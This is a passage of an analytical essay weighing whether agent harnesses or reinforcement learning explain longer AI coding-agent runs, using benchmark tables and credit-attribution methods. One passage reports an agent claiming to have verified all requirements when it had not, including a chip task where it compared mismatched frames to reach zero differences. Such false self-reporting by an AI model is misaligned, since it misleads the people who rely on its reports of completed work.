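A developer can look for absorption by running a model with and without one part of its harness. Let $S(\theta, H)$ be the success rate of a model with parameters $\theta$ in harness $H$, and let $H_{-f}$ be the same harness without the part that handles function $f$. To this model, the part is worth

$$v_f(\theta) = S(\theta, H) - S(\theta, H_{-f}).$$

Let $\theta_0$ be the model before training and $\theta_1$ the model after it. The model has absorbed $f$ if $v_f$ was clearly positive before training and is close to zero afterwards, and $S(\theta_1, H_{-f})$ is at least as high as $S(\theta_0, H)$. The last condition excludes a model that has only become worse at using $f$.

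Suppose that before training, an agent finishes 60% of jobs like the billing job when the harness reminds it to run the tests, and 40% when it doesn't. The reminder adds 20 points. If the agent finishes 65% either way after training, it no longer needs the reminder. If it finishes 80% with the reminder and 50% without, it has improved, but it depends on the reminder more than before, because the reminder now adds 30 points.

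In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found something close to both outcomes in one experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to repair software, with help from two teacher models. One wrote advice for each training task, explaining when and why a repair strategy applies but not which code to change. The other kept improving the harness's tools and its hooks, which are automatic messages triggered by the agent's actions.

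The benefit of the advice lasted after the researchers removed it. When tested without advice, a model trained with it in a basic harness averaged 38.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for a model trained without advice on twice as many rollouts. A model trained with advice that nearly gave the answer succeeded more often in training but averaged only 32.7% when tested without it, probably because it had not practiced finding the relevant code.

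Training with the tools and hooks made the model more dependent on this part of its harness. Removing them lowered its scores by 4.7 to 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark, while adding them to a model trained without them raised scores by only 2.0 to 5.3 points. Compaction-aware training can have the same effect, since Li and colleagues found that most of CompactionRL's gain on SWE-bench appeared only with compaction on.

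The work of crossing from one context window to the next involves eight functions, and a model can absorb some more fully than others.

| Function | What a model can learn | What stays in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the limit | To plan around a token count | Counting the tokens |
| Choosing when to compact | To pick a good moment | Forcing compaction before the window overflows |
| Choosing what to keep | To recognize what later steps will need | Copying instructions and recent steps word for word |
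| Writing the summary | To write all of it, even without detailed instructions | Passing it to the next window |
| Storing the history | To save notes and look up old events | The storage |
| Clearing the window and restarting | To request it | Doing it |
| Resuming | To continue without repeating work | Rebuilding the context and reconnecting the tools |
| Judging completion | To compare the work with the request | Running tests that the agent can't change |

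The entries in the last column follow from the fact that a model's parameters stay fixed during a run and the model can change its input only through requests to the harness. Even AutoCompact's agent, which determines when to compact, only issues a request that the harness carries out. A model that updated its parameters as it worked could store some of its history itself, but none of the agents discussed here does that.

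Judging completion is a harder case, because a model can learn to check its work and still use the wrong standard. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness. The agent ended 35 of them with a report, and in every report it stated that it had verified all the requirements.

One of these tasks was to design a game console chip whose video output had to match a reference exactly. The agent had no reference image, so it built its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with the model's. It reached zero differences only by comparing frame 60 from the model with frame 40 from the chip. When the harness prompted it to check everything again, it reused the same comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. A reminder to check could not help, because the agent needed a reference that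 it had not made itself.

### Three explanations for longer runs

A run can't continue past its first context window without a harness. Compaction can also help models that haven't been trained for it, as it did in three of Li and colleagues' four tests of CompactionRL's starting models. Changing the harness can affect a model's success rate far more than a round of training does. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four harnesses. Training raised its success rate in those harnesses by an average of 0.5 or 0.8 points, depending on how they compared rewards, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 7.1 points. The model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks on average even in the best harness, so the gap between these effects may not be as large for stronger agents.

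However, a harness can make runs longer without making them better. On Terminal-Bench 4, a later version of the command-line benchmark, GPT-6 Astra made 11,879 model calls in DeepSeek's harness and 2,560 in a minimal one called PI, for the same 63 tasks. It scored 52.4% in DeepSeek's harness and 60.3% in PI, at less than a quarter of the cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of up to 40 times in the tokens used per solved task, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points of each other. If "longer" means more tokens or more hours, the harness may be responsible for the extra length, but that length may be of little use.

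The case for crediting reinforcement learning is that a model scores higher in the same harness after training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) trained one 35-billion-parameter model in three harnesses. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. Each harness kept the same tools and context management, so a better harness can't explain these gains.

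A large gain from training can partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the harness beforehand. *Polar* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model in several harnesses. Its score rose from 3.8% to 26.4% in OpenAI's Codex, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code, which comes from the model's own developer. The trained model was still better in Qwen Code, so the gain in Codex probably came mostly from learning an unfamiliar way of calling tools and submitting work. This helps with long runs, because an agent can't finish one without submitting its work, but it isn't a general improvement in long tasks.

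General ability is the third possible explanation for longer runs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models using the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Newer models also kept better notes. After 14,000 steps of Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 had got only as far as the second town, and two of its 31 note files covered caterpillar Pokémon in almost the same words. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files in organized folders, including lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges.

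Elaborate harnesses also seem to add less to better models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The much more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6% with Opus 4.5, less than a point higher. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that OpenHands' advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet, although the advantage of richer harnesses didn't shrink steadily in every family of models.

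These comparisons rule out a better harness as the cause, but not training aimed at long runs. Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 were trained with compaction during reinforcement learning. If they were, some of the rise from 43% to 84% is due to that training. Outsiders can't separate its effect from that of general ability by comparing successive closed models, because a new release may improve both.

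### One model in several harnesses

Testing the same model in different harnesses shows how much its score depends on the harness. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of resampled results, or about half. In case Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed.

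A METR researcher noticed that Opus 4.5 sometimes stuck too closely to a plan in Claude Code. In one run, it discovered at the last of four steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. Claude Code's instructions encourage to-do lists for long tasks, and the researcher suggested that the model might avoid unchecking a finished item. To-do lists, a harness feature meant to help agents complete long tasks, may therefore sometimes keep them from changing their plans.

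Li, Zhou and colleagues found much larger differences. They ran five models in four harnesses, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The table gives the success rates on Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
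| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | Not tested |

Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI. Models did not reliably score best in their own developer's harness. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on the study's other two benchmarks but not on this one, and Codex never gave GPT its highest score. Each model attempted each task once, and one task is worth 1.6 points, so the small gaps could easily be chance. Claude's 17-task gap between OpenHands and PI is much harder to attribute to chance.

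Many of the differences came from how a harness handles errors. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block a run until the deadline. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI and did well there. Kimi lost runs to commands that never returned, and did better in openJiuwen, which stops a command after five minutes and reports the timeout. Kimi in effect relied on the harness for time limits that GPT set itself, although the study can't show whether GPT learned to do this from training in such harnesses. OpenHands ended 48 of Kimi's runs across the three benchmarks because Kimi kept repeating the same faulty edit command.

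Compaction can explain little of Kimi's advantage in openJiuwen, because that harness compacted on only one of Kimi's 63 tasks. On that task, it reduced about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The summary kept the location of the work, the measured scores, the rejected alternatives and where to resume, but the agent still failed the task. These evaluations show that the choice of harness can matter a great deal on hard tasks, but they provide little evidence about work that spans many context windows.

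### Whether each can have a share of the credit

There is arguably no single answer to how much the harness and the training each contributed to longer runs. The full gain requires both, and their effects interact, so the share credited to each depends on which is added first.

Let $S_{00}$ be the score with neither change, $S_{10}$ with only the new harness, $S_{01}$ with only the new training and $S_{11}$ with both. Adding the new harness changes the score by $S_{10}-S_{00}$ if it is added before the new training and by $S_{11}-S_{01}$ if it is added after. The difference between these two values is the interaction described earlier.

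Tang and colleagues compared a model trained in a basic harness with one trained while the tools and hooks were improving, running each with and without the final tools and hooks. Both models had received advice during training. In the table, "share" means the part of the total gain credited to the tools and hooks.

| Benchmark | Neither | Tools only | Training only | Both | Share if tools come first | Share if tools come last |
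|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 37% | 89% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 28.0% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 37.3% | 57% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 34.6% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 39.7% | 45% | 92% |

The 5.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is mostly due to training or almost entirely due to the harness, depending on the order in which the two are counted. The experiment didn't test compaction, although some of the new tools save context by limiting how much text they return. By the same calculation, compaction accounts for 23% or 85% of an 8.6-point gain for CompactionRL's larger model on SWE-bench, again depending on the order.

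The 9-billion-parameter model needed both changes to gain the full 5.4 points, since neither alone came close. This may not be true of other models. A more capable model might reach the same score in the basic harness with no special training, just as Opus 4.5 did almost as well in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands. If another model got its whole gain from compaction alone, the harness would deserve all the credit for that gain.

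The claim that the effects interact is easier to challenge. If the interaction is zero, the harness and training each get a definite share of the credit, whichever is added first. In ReSum's nine comparisons, the interaction averaged almost exactly zero, and in CompactionRL's tests of ordinary training it ranged from −7.5 to +2.2 points. Tang and colleagues trained each version of their model only once, so part of the interaction they found could be due to random variation between training runs.

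Still, the interaction between the tools and the matching training was positive on all three benchmarks and statistically significant in the combined results. It is also positive in log odds, which allow for gains being harder to make near 0% or 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the tools add 0.08 in log odds without the matching training and 0.19 with it. There is also reason to expect compaction-aware training in particular to interact with the harness, because a model can use what it has learned about summaries only when the harness compacts. The ordinary training in ReSum and CompactionRL gave models no practice with summaries, so its mixed results are at most weak evidence against such an interaction.

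The best objection to this conclusion is that some methods calculate a share without choosing an order. The Shapley value, which economists use to divide the proceeds of cooperation, averages over every order. On SWE-bench Verified it gives 3.4 points to the tools and 2.0 to the training. This is a reasonable way to divide a payment, but it doesn't predict how much the score will change when a developer changes the tools or the training. Removing the tools from the trained model lowers its score by 4.8 points, and giving them to the other model raises its score by 2.0.

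*MedicalHarness* (2026) uses another method, dividing the variation in scores across many models and harnesses into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. The size of each part depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. A standard calculation of this kind on the first four harness columns of the Terminal-Bench table attributes 88% of the variation to the model and 2% to the harness. The remaining 10% is interaction and chance, which a single run per task can't separate. When the three weaker models are removed, leaving only Claude and GPT, the model's share falls to 42%, and interaction and chance account for 46%.

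The argument therefore holds wherever the harness and training really do interact, but some questions about credit still have definite answers. A developer who already has compaction and is deciding whether to pay for training needs to know what the training would add in that harness. A developer who already has a trained model and wants to simplify the software needs to know what the harness adds to that model.

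### Three ways to test the explanations

The simplest test is to remove a part of the harness. Anthropic first cut many parts of its application-building harness at once. Performance fell, but it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineers then removed one part at a time and reviewed the results.

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. In the billing job, the warning about time zones might be in both the progress file and the summary. Removing either would do no harm, so both would look unnecessary, but removing both would cause the agent to break the invoices. A developer also has to run the test on an older model. If the older model didn't need the part either, the test shows that the part was useless, not that the new model learned to work without it.

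Moving a trained model to another harness tests whether its skill is general. The untrained model has to be tested there too, because the new harness may be better or worse for every model. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, training with the improved tools added 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified when the model had those tools but 0.6 points when it used the basic harness, so less than a fifth of the benefit carried over. Le and colleagues also tested their models in a fifth harness left out of training. The gains were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero, though a small real gain remains possible.

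Cursor trained and evaluated Composer 2 in its own harness. For some other models, it gives two scores, one from its own harness and one from the model's developer. In eight of the nine such pairs on public benchmarks, the score from Cursor's harness was lower. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8% in Cursor's harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's report. Safety filters refused three of its tasks, but that could explain at most about 3.4 of the 12.5 points. GPT-5.2's scores were much closer, at 60.5% and 62.2%. Developers may also have used different settings, so these gaps can't be attributed entirely to the harness.

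The most informative pair of scores is for Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor built Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, a gain of 8.6 points. But Kimi's developer reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, which reduces the gain to 0.7 points. Much of the improvement on this benchmark may therefore come from learning to work in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, well above both of Kimi's scores, 47.3% and 50.8%, so training probably did more there than familiarize the model with the harness. Cursor doesn't report running both models in another harness, which would be needed to find out how much of the improvement is general and whether Composer's skill at summarizing depends on Cursor's format.

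OpenAI recommends its Codex models only for coding tasks in Codex or similar environments, but describes GPT-5.1 as a general-purpose model. This suggests OpenAI expects some of the training's benefit to depend on the harness. It's unclear whether this applies to the compaction training, since familiarity with Codex's tools would be enough to explain the recommendation. The evidence is also mixed, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do worse in Codex than in METR's usual harness.

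Varying the training and the harness together is the most informative of the three tests, because it shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. Tang and colleagues did this for tools, and CompactionRL comes closest to doing it for compaction. To test the effect of general ability as well, a developer would repeat the four combinations with a weaker and a stronger model, for eight in total. The tasks would also need to be long enough to require many compactions, as the billing job does. Training each version more than once would be expensive, but a difference of three or four points is hard to trust without it.

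### Training the summary or keeping the whole history

Cursor and Anthropic have worked on different functions in the table above. Cursor makes compaction part of reinforcement learning, so that Composer gets better at choosing what to keep. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, stores everything outside the context window, which makes that choice easier to reverse.

The store is a log called the session. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, from which a developer can reconstruct the whole run at any point. If the invoices in the billing job break at step 200, for instance, the agent could call `getEvents()` to reread the steps just before the first change to the date code.

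The log also protects a run from software failures. In Anthropic's earlier design, the harness, the log and the agent's working files shared one container, a sealed-off environment on a server, and a crash there lost the session. Now nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash, because a new copy can load the log and resume from the last event. Training couldn't give a model this ability, since a model has no record of its own to resume from.

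Anthropic separates storage from the rest of context management because it can't predict what future models will need. The harness can compact the history, trim old tool results or rearrange the events that the agent fetches. When a new model needs less of this, Anthropic can change the harness without changing the stored log. Cursor's approach ties the model more closely to the harness, which is easier for a company that controls both.

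A log only helps if the agent uses it. In the earlier example, the warning about time zones had a 40% chance of surviving 18 compactions. If an agent that had lost the warning found it in the log half the time, the overall chance of having the warning would rise to 70%. If it found the warning one time in ten, the chance would be 46%. The lower figure may be closer to what untrained models do, since an agent that has forgotten a problem has little reason to search for it, and the agents in Fan and colleagues' study often never used their tool for retrieving old outputs.

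A developer could combine the two designs by training a model to write summaries that point to the relevant part of a log. Running that model with and without the log would also test for absorption. If the trained model did equally well on long tasks without the log, while an untrained model did much worse, the trained model would have learned to choose what to keep.
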